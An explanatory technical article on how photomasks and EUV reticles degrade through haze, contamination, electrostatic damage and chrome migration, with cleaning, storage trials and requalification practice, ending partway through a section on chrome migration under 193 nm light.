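# Photomask and EUV reticle lifetimes: degradation, cleaning and requalification

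## What a photomask is and what ends its life

A photomask, or reticle, is a flat plate about six inches square that carries the pattern for one layer of a computer chip. A lithography scanner shines light on the mask and projects a shrunken image of the pattern onto a silicon wafer coated with light-sensitive resist. A chip factory, or fab, uses the same mask on thousands of wafers, and the mask slowly degrades. Deposits grow and particles land on it, light and electric fields alter its films, and cleaning can remove a little of the pattern along with the dirt. So fabs inspect their masks at intervals, clean them, and eventually retire them.

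### How a scanner uses a mask

Chipmakers build a chip by stacking patterned layers. The textbook chapter *Overview of Lithography* describes the steps for each layer. The fab coats the wafer with resist, aligns the mask with the patterns already on the wafer, exposes the resist through the mask and washes away the resist that the light has made soluble (with some resists, the unexposed part washes away instead). An etch or an ion implant then acts only where the resist is gone.

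The scanner prints one rectangle of the wafer, called the exposure field, then moves the wafer and prints the same image beside it, repeating until the wafer is full. Within a field, the light falls only on a narrow slit, and the mask and the wafer slide past it together. Leading-edge optics shrink the image by a factor of four, so the mask has to travel four times as fast as the wafer. One exposure takes about a tenth of a second.

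The size of the plate limits the size of the field that a scanner can print. The plate is 152 mm on each side. If the machine needs a 10 mm border on every edge to grip it, 132 mm remain for the pattern, which becomes 33 mm on the wafer after fourfold reduction. Standard production scanners print fields of 26 by 33 mm. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and the scanner maker ASML plan a pilot line for larger, 12-inch masks by 2031 and production with them by 2033 (TSMC, 2026).

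Shrinking the image also shrinks errors in line width on the mask, and small defects often become too small for the lens to resolve. But a defect that is large enough to print will print every time. The AMD Ryzen processor that the textbook uses as an exercise measures 22 by 9.7 mm, so three fit side by side in one field. A speck on one of the three patterns ruins the same chip in every field of every wafer, a third of the output, until somebody notices. With one very large chip per field, the speck can ruin the entire output. In *Mask Complexity, Cost, And Change*, a Semiconductor Engineering round table of mask experts, lithography consultant Harry Levinson said that the maker of an 800 mm² graphics processor probably wants a protective film over the mask, while a memory chip with spare cells can tolerate some defects.

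Each layer needs its own mask, and each chip design needs its own mask set, according to SemiAnalysis' *The dark side of the semiconductor*. Older chips take around 30 masks and the most advanced ones usually take 70 to 80. Nvidia's count for its H100 processor is 89, according to 3DTested's *New chip crunch looming?*. The number has grown partly because of multiple patterning, in which the fab splits a layer over two or more masks because its features are too fine for a single exposure. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light reverses some of this growth, since one EUV exposure can replace as many as four with the older 193 nm light. SemiAnalysis estimates that a mask set costs over $10 million for a 7 nm process and approaching $40 million for the newest ones, which is a good reason to try cleaning a mask before replacing it.

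### A window for 193 nm, a mirror for EUV

The two kinds of mask differ because they are used with light of different photon energies. A photon's energy in electronvolts is about 1,240 divided by its wavelength in nanometres, which gives 6.4 eV at 193 nm and 92 eV at the 13.5 nm of EUV, about fourteen times as much.

Fused silica (quartz glass) is the most practical of the few very pure materials that still transmit light at 6.4 eV (193 nm). *Photolithography at 193 nm* (Rothschild, Goodman and colleagues, 1992), which dates from when the technique was still a laboratory project, reports absorption of 0.005 to 0.07 per centimetre, depending on the grade. A mask plate a quarter of an inch thick would therefore absorb between 0.3% and 4% of the light, so a 193 nm mask can be a transparent plate with an opaque pattern on it.

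Grenon, Volk and colleagues (2004), in *The Crystal Growth and Reticle Degradation Exposé*, describe how a photomask is assembled. The pattern sits on a quartz plate and is made of chrome or of molybdenum silicide, which deliberately lets a little light through to sharpen the image. Adhesive holds an aluminium frame to the plate, and a thin polymer film, the pellicle, is stretched across the frame. A particle that lands on the pellicle is several millimetres above the pattern, too far out of focus to print. Apart from a small vent in the frame, the pellicle seals in any air, glue vapour and cleaning residue beneath it, which the scanner then exposes to ultraviolet light. Grenon and colleagues regard this enclosed space as a nearly ideal photochemical reactor. The reactions produce haze, which consists of crystals or deposits that grow on the mask in storage and use.

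The quartz in a 193 nm mask hardly wears, and the failures occur on its surface. Rothschild and colleagues calculated that the lens nearest the wafer, where the light is most concentrated, would stay within specification for about ten years of full-time production. The beam is four times wider in each direction at the mask, so it is roughly a sixteenth as intense, and damage to the glass grows with the square of the intensity.

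An EUV mask has to be a mirror because no material transmits 92 eV light well enough to serve as a window. *EUV optics lifetime* (van Kampen, 2016), a set of slides from ASML's research department, gives the absorption of EUV light as about 5% for ten nanometres of carbon and about 10% for one nanometre of tin. A quarter of an inch of glass would let nothing through. Lenses would fail for the same reason, so EUV scanners use mirrors in a vacuum chamber, as ASML's *Lenses and mirrors* explains.

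An EUV mask starts as a plate of glass that barely expands when it warms up. The manufacturer coats it with 40 to 50 pairs of molybdenum and silicon films. Each pair is about 7 nm thick, close to half the wavelength of EUV light, so the faint reflections from all the pairs add up. *EUV-induced low pressure hydrogen and H2/Sn plasmas* (Piskin, Volynets and colleagues, 2025) puts the theoretical limit for such a mirror's reflectivity at about 70%. A capping layer of ruthenium, a few nanometres thick, protects the mirror. The absorber, which forms the dark pattern, sits on top and is usually a tantalum compound. The standard absorber is about 60 nm thick in the comparisons in *EUV masks*, by Philipsen, Thakare and colleagues from the Belgian research institute imec. All the layers that reflect or absorb the light lie within half a micrometre of the surface, so even a nanometre of dirt or lost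 metal matters.

A pellicle blocks more light on an EUV reticle than on a 193 nm mask, because the reticle reflects the light back through it. A pellicle that transmits 90% of the light on each pass transmits 81% in total, so some fabs print without one.

ASML's scanners run with about 5 pascals of hydrogen, a twenty-thousandth of atmospheric pressure, although a perfect vacuum would be best for the light (van de Kerkhof, Yakunin and colleagues, *EUV-induced Hydrogen Plasma*, 2021). The hydrogen is needed because any real vacuum holds traces of oil vapour and water. EUV light cracks the oil into a film of carbon and frees oxygen from the water, and the oxygen attacks the ruthenium. Van Kampen estimated that a hydrocarbon pressure of a trillionth of a millibar would deposit 0.01 nm of carbon a day, nearly 4 nm a year, on optics that have to last for years. Hydrogen absorbs little EUV, and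 the light it does absorb breaks some of its molecules into atoms and ions. These remove the carbon as methane and turn ruthenium oxide back into metal, with water as the by-product.

The hydrogen plasma that provides this cure can also damage the surfaces around it. With a 250 W light source, about 50 W reaches an 11 cm by 1 cm strip of the mask, in 50,000 pulses a second. Printing one field takes a burst of about 5,000 pulses, after which the light stops for a few milliseconds while the wafer moves to the next position.

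### How much change a mask can take

Engineers judge a mask by what it prints, mostly by the critical dimension (CD), the width of the pattern features that must be held to specification. Suppose a layer has lines 25 nm wide and the fab tolerates an error of 5%, or 1.25 nm. The pattern on the mask is four times larger, so the line there is 100 nm wide, and a mask error of 5 nm would use up the whole tolerance. With very fine patterns, an even smaller mask error would do so, because mask errors then shrink by less than a factor of four when printed.

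A fab also watches the process window, the range of focus and dose within which the pattern prints correctly. No scanner holds focus or dose perfectly steady, so the fab needs some margin in both. A thin film of contamination on the mask reduces the light reaching the wafer, and the CD drifts as it would at a lower dose. Operators can compensate for an even film by raising the dose, but if the film is patchy, no single setting suits the whole field. The wafers may still be good at this stage, but the margin is smaller, so deciding when to pull the mask is a matter of judgement.

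The margin is also shrinking for reasons unrelated to wear. *EUV mask technologies* (2024), a review of the mask industry, gives depth of focus as proportional to the wavelength divided by the square of the numerical aperture, a measure of how much light the optics collect. ASML's newest EUV scanners raise the numerical aperture from 0.33 to 0.55, which, other things being equal, reduces the depth of focus to 36% of its former value.

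Mask life is the number of wafers a mask prints before the fab retires it. It is easy to confuse with the number of wafers a mask prints between cleanings or under one pellicle. Mask life matters for monitoring chip production through a mask register, because the register shows which masks exist but not how many wafers each one prints. Two fabs with identical registered sets could produce very different numbers of chips if one keeps its masks in use longer.

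### Why masks go out of use

The most common problem is removable contamination (loose particles, haze and thin carbon films), which interrupts a mask's use but does not end its life. Some of it comes off without cleaning. Philipsen and colleagues report that exposure in the scanner removes carbon and oxide that form on EUV masks during storage.

Cleaning cannot reverse permanent changes. Chrome can creep across the quartz, an absorber line can lose width, and the surface of an EUV mirror can roughen. Cleaning can itself cause permanent change, so a fab that keeps removing contamination may also be shortening the mask's life.

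Some masks go out of use with nothing wrong with them. A mask set prints only one design, so when customers stop buying the chip, the set is worthless whatever its condition. A record of past use may therefore give only a minimum lifetime. If a mask printed 20,000 wafers (an illustrative number) and then went into storage because the product ended, we know that masks can last for at least 20,000 wafers, but not how many more they could print.

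### From delivery to cleaning and back

A 193 nm mask typically comes from the mask shop in a closed box, with its pellicle already on. The fab inspects it before first use because anything added in transit might print. The result is also the baseline for later inspections, which look for adders, meaning particles or defects that were not there the last time. The mask then waits in storage until a batch of wafers reaches its layer, goes into a scanner, prints the batch, and returns to storage.

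After a certain number of wafers or days, the fab requalifies the mask, checking it again to decide whether it can keep printing product wafers. The fab can inspect the mask directly, or it can do a print check, searching printed wafers for a defect that repeats in every field. If a spot looks doubtful, engineers can put the mask under a microscope that imitates the scanner's optics and shows whether the spot would print.

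A mask that fails because of dirt goes for cleaning, and the old pellicle has to come off first. After cleaning, a technician mounts a new pellicle. The mask is then inspected again before it returns to the scanner, because the glue, frame or handling may have contaminated it. Christopher Progler, chief technology officer of the mask maker Photronics, told Semiconductor Engineering that replacing the pellicle is a routine part of mask service, though far more costly and complicated on an EUV mask.

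Fabs that run EUV masks without pellicles skip the pellicle steps, but particles can fall straight onto the pattern. TSMC runs its masks this way to avoid losing light to the pellicle, and developed a dry cleaning method to go with it. Its engineers said they had cut the number of particles landing on a mask from hundreds per 10,000 wafers to single digits by tracing and removing the sources, Semiconductor Engineering reported. Micron, the American memory maker, also prints without pellicles. Its head of mask technology, Ezequiel Russell, said at the round table that the company has to clean its masks more often as a result, which shortens their lives, and needs duplicate masks for the same layer to keep the scanners running while others are being cleaned or inspected.

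## Haze on 193 nm masks and the trial at the Inotera fab

When chipmakers moved to 193 nm light in the early 2000s, crystals began to grow on masks that had arrived clean from the mask shop. Mask industry surveys from that decade found haze about ten times as common on 193 nm masks as on the older 248 nm masks. A 193 nm photon carries about 28% more energy than a 248 nm photon, and most materials absorb the shorter wavelength more strongly, so it causes more chemical reactions. Semiconductor Digest's *Organic growth on pattern side of reticles* (2005), by engineers from the inspection company KLA-Tencor and the consultant Brian Grenon, also attributes part of the problem to the change from 200 mm to 300 mm wafers. The larger wafer has 2.25 times the area, so a mask is exposed to roughly 2.25 times as much light for each wafer it prints.

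### How the crystals grow

The most common haze is ammonium sulfate, a salt better known as a fertiliser. It forms from ammonia and sulfuric acid:

2 NH₃ + H₂SO₄ → (NH₄)₂SO₄

Much of the sulfate comes from cleaning. Mask shops have long used a mixture of sulfuric acid and hydrogen peroxide because it removes organic dirt and metal particles very well, but some sulfate ions stay on the surface after the rinse. Ammonia comes from other cleaning solutions and from the air in the fab. Moisture on the mask helps the reaction by dissolving the ingredients so their ions can meet, though water does not appear in the equation.

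The mask also picks up vapours from its surroundings. *ArF lithography reticle crystal growth contributing factors* (Eschbach, Selassie and colleagues, 2004) names the air, the pellicle and the storage materials as sources that can contribute to several kinds of crystal growth over a mask's life. The glue that holds the pellicle is a particularly suspected source. Semiconductor Digest describes a well-known case involving Santovar, a preservative in the rubber that some manufacturers used to attach pellicles. Under ultraviolet light, the preservative reacted, evaporated and crystallised again along the edges of the chrome.

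These residues and vapours do little harm until the laser breaks some of their bonds and starts them reacting. The process then continues even in the dark. Levenson (2008), who edited the trade journal *Microlithography World*, reported that seed crystals can keep growing in storage, so a usable mask may become unusable in its box.

*Rapid and precise monitor of reticle haze* (Zavecz and Kasprowicz, 2007) lists the places on a mask where the first crystals are much more likely to form: chrome edges, repaired spots in the pattern, flaws in the quartz and places where the etch has undercut the chrome. Semiconductor Digest reported in 2005 that growth mostly starts on the borders of the pattern and in the scribe lanes, the strips between chips where a saw later cuts the wafer. The first crystals are about 100 nm across and partly transparent, and they grow larger and darker as they spread into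 the chips.

A 100 nm speck shrinks to 25 nm on the wafer, which is too small for a 193 nm scanner to print as a spot of its own. But it can do harm before it reaches printable size. Zavecz and Kasprowicz explain that a grain of haze scatters light and bends it like a tiny lens, disturbing features two microns or more away. The process window shrinks in those patches, and the fab can start losing chips well before the mask as a whole has darkened. On one mask, where the cleaning system itself had deposited haze, the average dose had to rise by 2.6 mJ/cm². A higher dose means a slower scan, so the fab also loses output. (Zavecz's company sells the software that they used to detect the haze, which may colour their view of how early a fab needs to look.)

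### Identifying the deposits and their sources

According to Grenon and colleagues, the first analyses of deposits under pellicles found ammonium sulfate and cyanuric acid, a nitrogen-containing organic compound, but did not establish where the ingredients came from. DuPont Photomasks, a large American mask maker, set out to find their source before its 193 nm business grew. Semiconductor Digest's *Haze control* (2004) gives the company's account.

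DuPont first asked its customers to let it monitor masks in use. It found marked growth on the unpatterned glass side of masks at less than a kilojoule of total exposure. On one mask, the haze matched the areas that the laser had lit, which is good evidence that the light was necessary. The fabs missed this growth because they routinely inspected the patterned side, through the pellicle.

An outside laboratory then analysed the haze by Raman spectroscopy and time-of-flight secondary-ion mass spectrometry. In Raman spectroscopy, a laser shines on the deposit, and a small part of the scattered light shifts in frequency by amounts that depend on the molecule. The haze gave a peak at 975 cm⁻¹, which points to ammonium sulfate. In time-of-flight secondary-ion mass spectrometry, a beam of ions knocks charged fragments off the top few ångströms of the surface, and the time each fragment takes to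 reach a detector gives its mass. The laboratory compared the results with those from an unexposed mask. It found no cyanuric acid this time and ruled out organic vapours as the cause.

To separate the possible sources of haze, DuPont built a test chamber with a 193 nm laser that could grow haze in days, rather than the weeks or months it took in a scanner. In one experiment, the engineers cleaned a mask with an improved process and used gas baffles to localise the airborne contamination. Haze still formed, in a pattern set by the air. In another, they took a mask that had been through ordinary production cleaning and exposed it to the laser in air with no detectable sulfates or amines (relatives of ammonia). Haze formed from the residue on the mask alone. Either source was therefore enough to cause haze, and a fab that dealt with only one could expect more haze from the other.

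DuPont's tests suggested that the pellicle and the packaging did not cause haze, but later the same year Eschbach and colleagues listed both among the causes. The disagreement may be due to dose. DuPont limited its finding to the total energy used in its study, and vapour released slowly from glue or plastic could easily take longer to cause haze. Results after mask makers removed the sulfate suggest that Eschbach and colleagues were right to suspect the pellicle and the packaging.

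### What better cleaning achieved

DuPont concluded that a 193 nm mask could tolerate only about a tenth of the residue allowed on a 248 nm mask. It developed cleaning processes to reach that level and said repeated irradiation had shown that the remaining residue was harmless for the life of the mask. It also tried covering the back of the mask with a fluoropolymer film, which buried any residue left there after cleaning.

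Other mask makers replaced sulfuric acid with chemicals such as ozonated water. Engineers at one company reported that sulfate-free cleaning greatly reduced the ions on the mask but extended its life only slightly. They explained that vapour from the pellicle was combining with leftover ammonium to form haze near the pellicle frame.

The three masks that KLA-Tencor and Grenon examined in 2005 fit this explanation. They carried less sulfate than usual and about the usual amount of ammonium, but still had growing defects. On two of the masks, the defects were too small for Raman analysis, but mass spectrometry found high levels of hydrocarbons or fluorine there. On the third, the Raman spectrum clearly showed cyanuric acid. KLA-Tencor and Grenon also named ammonium oxalate as typical of the new growth and suggested that it could form from ammonia, carbon dioxide and water. If so, the supply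 of ingredients is practically unlimited, since all three are present in air. They compared the space under the pellicle to Stanley Miller's 1953 experiment, in which a discharge through methane, ammonia and water vapour produced amino acids, because in both cases the product depends on the ingredients. They also found that the organic deposits grew faster than the old sulfate ones and blocked more light.

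Mask makers therefore began treating the surface as well as cleaning it. The engineers who had seen little benefit from sulfate-free cleaning found that baking the mask to drive off water let it take 2.5 times as much exposure before haze appeared near the pellicle. A chemical treatment let it take four times as much. *Haze growth on reticles* (McDonald, Chalom and colleagues, 2009) reported a stronger result for a treatment from the joint mask centre of Micron and Photronics. Treated phase-shift masks, whose pattern lets a little light through, showed no haze after very heavy use and stayed usable for their full life. This is the developers' own assessment, but it suggests that haze may be avoidable.

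*Ultra-Trace Sulfate Ion Removal on Photomasks for Haze Reduction* (2016) describes exposing the mask to 172 nm ultraviolet light and then rinsing it with hot purified water. This left half as much sulfate on the molybdenum silicide film as traditional cleaning did, and 80% less on quartz. Experience with sulfate-free cleaning gives reason to doubt that the number of wafers printed would improve as much.

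The film can also supply material for haze. Analysts had found crystals containing molybdenum, sulfate and ammonium on phase-shift masks, while those on bare quartz were ammonium sulfate. Kuroki, Matsui and Kojima (2024), in *Evaluation and countermeasures verification of haze on ArF PSM*, studied particles of molybdenum oxide and ammonium molybdate that formed during exposure. They suspected that the cleaning liquid dissolves a little molybdenum from the pattern and leaves it on the quartz. An accelerated irradiation test supported this by producing a large amount of haze on the quartz. They then covered the film with a protective layer to keep the liquid away from it. Masks with this layer had more than four times the haze resistance of conventional ones, and their CD changed less under irradiation. If Kuroki and colleagues are right, changing the storage box cannot fully solve the problem,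 because the molybdenum comes from the mask.

### The trial at Inotera

Inotera, a memory-chip maker in Taiwan, had worked on haze with its suppliers but achieved only marginal improvements. Entegris, an American supplier of contamination-control equipment, then offered Inotera a storage system called Clarilite, and the two companies agreed to test it in production. The account of the trial comes from Entegris' own marketing case study, *A New Solution For Reticle Haze Prevention*.

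The goal was to print up to 20,000 wafers before a mask's first clean. Inotera expected this to make its lithography department more profitable and to ease the logistics of constant cleaning and inspection. Before the trial, it sometimes had to buy duplicate mask sets to keep up with demand.

The system was designed to keep each mask dry and clean whenever it was not printing. Each mask sat in a sealed pod. While the pod was in the stocker (the automated store for masks), a line fed it a constant flow of very dry purified air. The patent *System for purging reticle storage* (2014), filed in June 2007, describes such a pod. Gas enters through ports in the base, spreads through a porous diffuser, flows around the mask and leaves through a filter. The flow carries away contaminants and dries the filter. When a robot disconnects the pod and takes it to a scanner, valves close the ports and the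 dried filter absorbs moisture and other contaminants.

The patent's target is less than 10 parts per billion of water in the pod. Clean-room air at 40% relative humidity is about 1% water vapour, roughly a million times as much. Removing the water slows the formation of ammonium sulfate even if some acid and ammonia remain.

Inotera and Entegris ran two versions in parallel, one with a constant purge of idle masks and one with an intermittent purge. The intermittent version proved impractical because it took up too much of the stocker robot's time. Entegris' chart of the results compares four arrangements:

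| Storage | Pod |
|---|---|
| Standard storage | Apparently a competitor's |
| Nitrogen-filled cabinet | Apparently a competitor's |
| Intermittent purge | Entegris |
| Constant purge with very dry air | Entegris, new model |

Entegris reported that nitrogen cabinets and simple purges with nitrogen or dry air were significantly better than the original storage, and that Clarilite offered "more than four times the performance". It is unclear whether the factor of four is relative to the original storage or to the other remedies. The chart's axis for wafers printed between cleans stops at 50,000. If the comparison is with the original storage and the best result fits on the chart, Inotera's masks had previously lasted at most about 12,500 wafers between cleans, which would fit with the fab regarding 20,000 as a worthwhile target.

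Inotera raised the target to 70,000 wafers during the trial, so the masks had presumably passed 20,000. The 70,000 figure was a target rather than a result. Inotera also decided to use the system for all the phase-shift masks in its new fab from June 2007. I find this decision the most persuasive part of the account, because a customer was willing to spend money based on what it had seen.

The trial cannot show which part of the system made the difference, because the pod, the gas and the purging schedule all changed together. Entegris gives neither the number of masks in each group nor the spread of the results. Tseng, Chiou and colleagues (2009) give some of these figures for an unnamed factory that mass-produced memory chips and also purged its pods. More than 20 masks there printed an average of over 100,000 wafers each before needing cleaning. After the factory switched to pods made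 of a plastic that gives off less vapour, with redesigned purge nozzles, the average rose above 170,000 and the best mask reached 300,000.

Tseng and colleagues saw no significant difference between nitrogen and very dry air, which suggests that a steady flow of clean, dry gas through the pod matters more than the choice of gas. The nitrogen cabinet at Inotera may have done worse because it surrounded the pods with dry gas without flushing them. Entegris prefers dry air partly because it is cheaper and carries no risk of suffocation, and the finding doesn't affect those reasons.

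Other fabs soon adopted the method. Kishkovich, Kielbaso and Halbmaier (2010), in *Reticle haze control*, wrote that low-humidity storage had become an industry standard within three years. They were describing Entegris' own invention, so they may have overstated how widely it was used.

### How common haze is now

The surveys that found the ten-to-one ratio are about twenty years old, and there seems to be no public count for 2025 or 2026. More recent papers, including the 2024 molybdenum study, show that haze has persisted. Grenon and Brinkley (2016), in *Identification of a new source of reticle contamination*, still called contamination under the pellicle a major contributor to mask costs and lost chips. Penley and Bekka (2017), in *Characterization and reduction of pellicle degradation due to haze formation*, described haze as an increasingly significant problem.

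SPIE's *Photomask Technology 2025* (2025), the proceedings of the main American mask conference, lists 65 papers. One has haze in its title, a poster on how haze forms on 193 nm masks and how to prevent it. The five papers in the session on mask life all concern EUV masks or the tools for measuring them. Researchers have moved on to EUV, but this is little evidence of how often an ordinary fab has to clean a 193 nm mask. Bruker's *Photomask Repair*, a product page for a machine that removes haze, calls the problem "increasingly pervasive and costly", though Bruker has a commercial interest in that claim.

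### Why haze limits the interval more than the life

Cleaning usually removes haze. Zavecz and Kasprowicz followed a mask as haze appeared and grew, and found that the required dose returned to normal after a clean. They expect other masks to recover in the same way unless processing has badly damaged the plate. The figures from Inotera and from Tseng and colleagues are therefore intervals between cleans, and a mask's total life can be several times longer.

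Haze does shorten that life indirectly, through the cleaning. Repeated wet cleans change how much light a phase-shift film transmits and how far it shifts the light's phase, so mask makers limit their number. If the intervals are equal, the total is simple to work out:

mask life = wafers per interval × (number of cleans + 1)

Suppose, for illustration, that a mask can withstand four cleans, which gives it five intervals of use. At 20,000 wafers per interval it prints 100,000 wafers, and at 170,000 it prints 850,000. Better storage then lets the mask print 8.5 times as many wafers with the same number of cleans. The limit on cleans is also somewhat flexible. One group of engineers simulated what each mask would print after several cleans and found that it could withstand more cleans than the standard specifications allowed.

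A mask that needs cleaning more often also spends more time out of production. Levenson reported that a wet clean at a mask shop took at least three days and cost $6,000, so a fab needed a second mask, at $100,000, to keep printing. At 1,000 wafers a day, a mask cleaned every 20,000 wafers is sent out every 20 days. If it is cleaned every 170,000 wafers, it is sent out about twice a year, and the fab may be able to do without the second mask.

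Cleaning can make haze return sooner. *Haze and sun for mask symposium* (Levenson, October 2008) quotes a warning from Franklin Kalk, a mask engineer, that removing the pellicle's adhesive leaves sulfate on the surface. A few months earlier, the American firm Rave had announced a laser that avoided this problem by vaporising the haze through the pellicle, which took eight hours and cost about $1,500. In one demonstration it cleaned a plate with more than 350 defects per square millimetre and left two. Rave said that the $4 million machine would pay for itself in 6 to 12 months. At a saving of $4,500 per clean, that would take about 890 cleans, or two to five a day, although avoiding the cost of duplicate masks would make it pay for itself sooner. This is a sales estimate, but it gives an idea of how much cleaning a large fab was doing.

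By then pellicle damage from the laser had overtaken haze as the leading reason for fabs to send 193 nm masks back, according to an industry survey presented at the October symposium. Replacing the pellicle fixes that damage. Engineers at the symposium also described masks that still printed unevenly after the haze had been removed. One suspected cause was chrome that had moved across the quartz.

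## Electrostatic damage and chrome migration in test reticles

Both electric fields and 193 nm light can move chrome across the quartz of a mask. The damage looks much the same in both cases, but the precautions differ, and some measures fabs took against static electricity may have made slow chrome migration worse.

Sparks first drew attention to static damage in masks. A 1998 article on static damage to masks in the trade magazine Yield Management Solutions described a large European chipmaker whose yield on an established product fell to zero over a short period in 1997.

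### How a charged object harms a mask it never touches

The chrome shapes on many masks are separate islands on insulating quartz. If a charged plastic box is held near such a mask, its field pushes electrons towards one end of each island until the whole island is at a single voltage. The voltage that would otherwise be spread along the islands then falls across the narrow gaps between them. The mask remains neutral overall because no charge has entered or left it.

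For two equal lines lying end to end along the field, a rough estimate is:

voltage across the gap ≈ field × distance between the centres of the lines

Rider (2018), in *Current understanding of the electrostatic risk to reticles used in microelectronics*, simulated two lines 25 µm long, separated by a gap of 250 nm, in a field of 7,000 volts per metre. Multiplying the field by the line length gives an estimate of 0.18 V between the lines. The simulation gave about 0.1 V, which is an average field of 400,000 volts per metre across the gap. At the edge where the chrome meets the quartz, the simulated field exceeded 900,000 volts per metre, about 130 times the field outside. The strongest fields occur at the ends of long lines near the border of the pattern.

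If the outside field then stays constant, charge slowly leaks across the quartz and cancels the field in the gap. When the box is removed, the displaced charge flows back and stresses the gap again in the opposite direction. Rider therefore argues that the number of changes in the field matters as well as its strength.

Static builds up easily in clean rooms. Englisch and Levit (2001), in *Canary reticle*, explain that the air filters remove the ions that would neutralise a charged surface, the air is dry, and many of the objects in use are excellent insulators. The very dry storage that Inotera used against haze makes the problem worse, because a film of moisture on the quartz would help charge leak away.

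### Sparks in the Canary reticle

Around 2000, most engineers believed that static damaged a mask only when the mask itself was charged. Andreas Englisch of DuPont Photomasks designed the Canary reticle, a test mask far more sensitive to static than a production mask. His patent, *Test photomask and method for investigating ESD-induced reticle defects*, describes a mask of this type. Its basic unit is a chrome square 1 mm wide, with a line 200 µm long and 2.5 µm wide that runs towards the next square and stops 1.5 µm short of it.

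The large squares make the mask sensitive. By the estimate above, a field of 7,000 volts per metre would put about 8 V across the gap, nearly fifty times as much as between the 25 µm lines. The units form strings, with five strings in a group and six groups on the plate. The gaps can range from 1.5 to 4 µm, so the widest gap that shows damage indicates how severe the stress was. An engineer sends the mask through one machine or a production mask's full route, then examines the gaps with a microscope or an automated inspection tool. Englisch expected one or a few passes to reveal damage that a production mask might show only after hundreds or thousands.

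Montoya, Levit and Englisch (2001), in *A study of the mechanisms for ESD damage to reticles*, placed Canary and production masks near, but not touching, a high-voltage electrode and used an antenna to detect the radio pulse from any spark. The masks began to spark with 2,000 V on the electrode. Raising the voltage to 17,000 V and returning it to zero left visible damage. A hundred exposures to 7,500 V also left visible damage, though a single exposure did not, so damage too small to see can accumulate. Masks with smaller features sparked at lower voltages.

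Recordings from these experiments appear in Rider (2019), *A critique of the approach to controlling electrostatic risk in semiconductor production*. They show a series of sparks as the voltage rose and another series, with the opposite sign, as it fell. The second series came from charge returning to where it had started.

International Sematech, a chip-industry research consortium, then tried the same thing on masks of a current production design. In *Creating and measuring photomask damage*, Rudack, Pendley and colleagues (2003) damaged masks for 0.25 µm chips without touching them. The masks for metal wiring suffered most because their relatively long lines pick up more voltage from a given field.

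A spark across a 1 µm gap needs about 150 V. Electrons escape from the sharp edge of the chrome and ionise the air, and a large current flows for a few nanoseconds, which can vaporise the chrome on both sides of the gap. A fab usually notices quite quickly, because the mask suddenly starts printing bad wafers.

### Migration below the spark threshold

Gavin Rider, a surface physicist at the mask-handling company Microtome, re-examined hundreds of images of the masks that Sematech had damaged. The images came from an atomic force microscope, which maps surface height with a fine tip. He concluded in 2003 that much of what engineers had called low-level spark damage had occurred without a spark, when the electric field moved the chrome. He named this process electric-field-induced migration (EFM). In *A need for reassessing risk management in reticle handling* (Semiconductor Digest, 2004),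 he put the smallest visible damage at ten times the CD error that the industry's roadmap allowed.

Electric-field-induced migration (EFM) takes two forms. In a weaker field, chromium atoms at the base of a line loosen and spread onto the quartz as a thin film. In a stronger field, atoms at the edge of the line become positive ions, which the field pulls towards the opposite line until, given enough time, they bridge the gap.

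Many people doubted that solid chrome could move like this at room temperature. Rider and Kalkur (2008), in *Experimental quantification of reticle electrostatic damage below the threshold for ESD*, tested the idea by wiring a power supply to the features of a test mask, so that they knew the exact voltage across each gap. They applied between 1 and 100 V and recorded the current throughout, which would also have revealed any sparks, but none occurred. A small current flowed at every voltage, and it depended on which side was positive, as one would expect if chromium ions carried part of it.

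Afterwards, the atomic force microscope showed the same damage as on the masks from the field experiments. Migration began at 1 V across a 1 µm gap, a fifth of the earlier estimate. A spark across the same gap takes about 150 V, so migration starts in a field more than 100 times weaker than sparking requires. An independent team later reproduced the migration with as little as 3 V.

Height profiles from the 1 µm gaps show how the damage developed. After 15 seconds at 50 V, a skirt had formed that met the quartz at about 10 degrees. After 15 seconds at 100 V, the skirt was larger and the line itself had begun to change shape. After 300 seconds at 100 V, the line was badly deformed. The thin edge of the skirt concentrates the electric field, so Rider expects a damaged mask to deteriorate faster than a new one.

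Rider and Kalkur measured a change in CD of 3 to 6 nm per second. At the faster rate, a mask would exceed the 5 nm error tolerance of a 25 nm printed line in under a second. But they measured that rate with 100 V applied continuously throughout the test. A mask in a fab experiences brief pulses at far lower voltages, so these rates don't give its lifetime, and the threshold is the more useful result.

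As chip features shrink, the same external field induces less voltage across each gap but a stronger field within it, so sparks become rarer and EFM becomes more likely. A fab that sees fewer sparks may mistakenly conclude that it has solved its static problem.

How often EFM ruins production masks is much less certain. In one case, a fab lost yield although the mask had passed its regular inspections, and a destructive analysis found migrated chrome on the clear areas. Rider also cites a loss of over $1 million in 2004 from repeated damage to a single sensitive mask, but his source is a private communication. His employer, which funded his 2018 review, sells mask-handling products. Few fabs cut up a failed mask to look for a film of chromium, so the small number of confirmed cases is weak evidence of how common the damage is.

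### Do phase-shift masks escape?

In *Characterization of electrostatic discharge threshold voltage of phase-shift mask reticle*, Razman, Isa and colleagues (2022) tested a phase-shift mask, whose features are made of molybdenum silicide instead of chrome. They raised the voltage to 100 V in half-volt steps across gaps of 80, 110 and 160 nm, and saw no sparks or electric field-induced migration (EFM).

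A chrome mask with the same layout served as the control. At the 80 nm gap, chrome began to move at about 48.5 V, bridged the gap at 77.5 V and vaporised at 78.5 V. At 110 nm, current began to flow at 75 V and the bridge burned out at 88.5 V. The 160 nm gap survived the full 100 V.

Razman and colleagues attribute the difference to the work function, the energy needed to pull an electron out of a material. They give 4.5 electronvolts for chromium and 4.6 for molybdenum silicide. In the formula they use, the field needed for breakdown rises with the square of the work function:

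(4.6 ÷ 4.5)² ≈ 1.04

That is an increase of about 4%, which would raise the failure voltage at the 80 nm gap from 78.5 V to roughly 82 V. The phase-shift mask withstood 100 V, so another property of the film, perhaps its electrical resistance, probably accounts for most of the difference.

The evidence on EFM is weaker than the evidence on sparks. Razman and colleagues inspected the masks with an optical microscope, whereas Rider and Kalkur needed an atomic force microscope to see the early stages. On the chrome control, Razman and colleagues first noticed migration at 48.5 V across 80 nm, an average field about 600 times as strong as the one at which Rider and Kalkur detected it. A method that missed early damage on chrome could also have missed it on molybdenum silicide. The study gives good reason to think that phase-shift masks resist sparks better than chrome masks do. Razman and colleagues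 also propose a separate, looser limit for phase-shift masks, but I would not relax the EFM limits based on this study.

### Chrome migration under 193 nm light

In 2006, fabs began to find that chrome had migrated on masks that should have been almost immune to electrostatic damage. *Cr migration on 193nm binary photomasks* (Bruley, Burr and colleagues, 2009) describes dark-field masks, which are mostly chrome with small openings for the vias (the vertical connections between wiring layers). Chrome had spread into the openings and blocked part of the light, so the resist beneath was underexposed.

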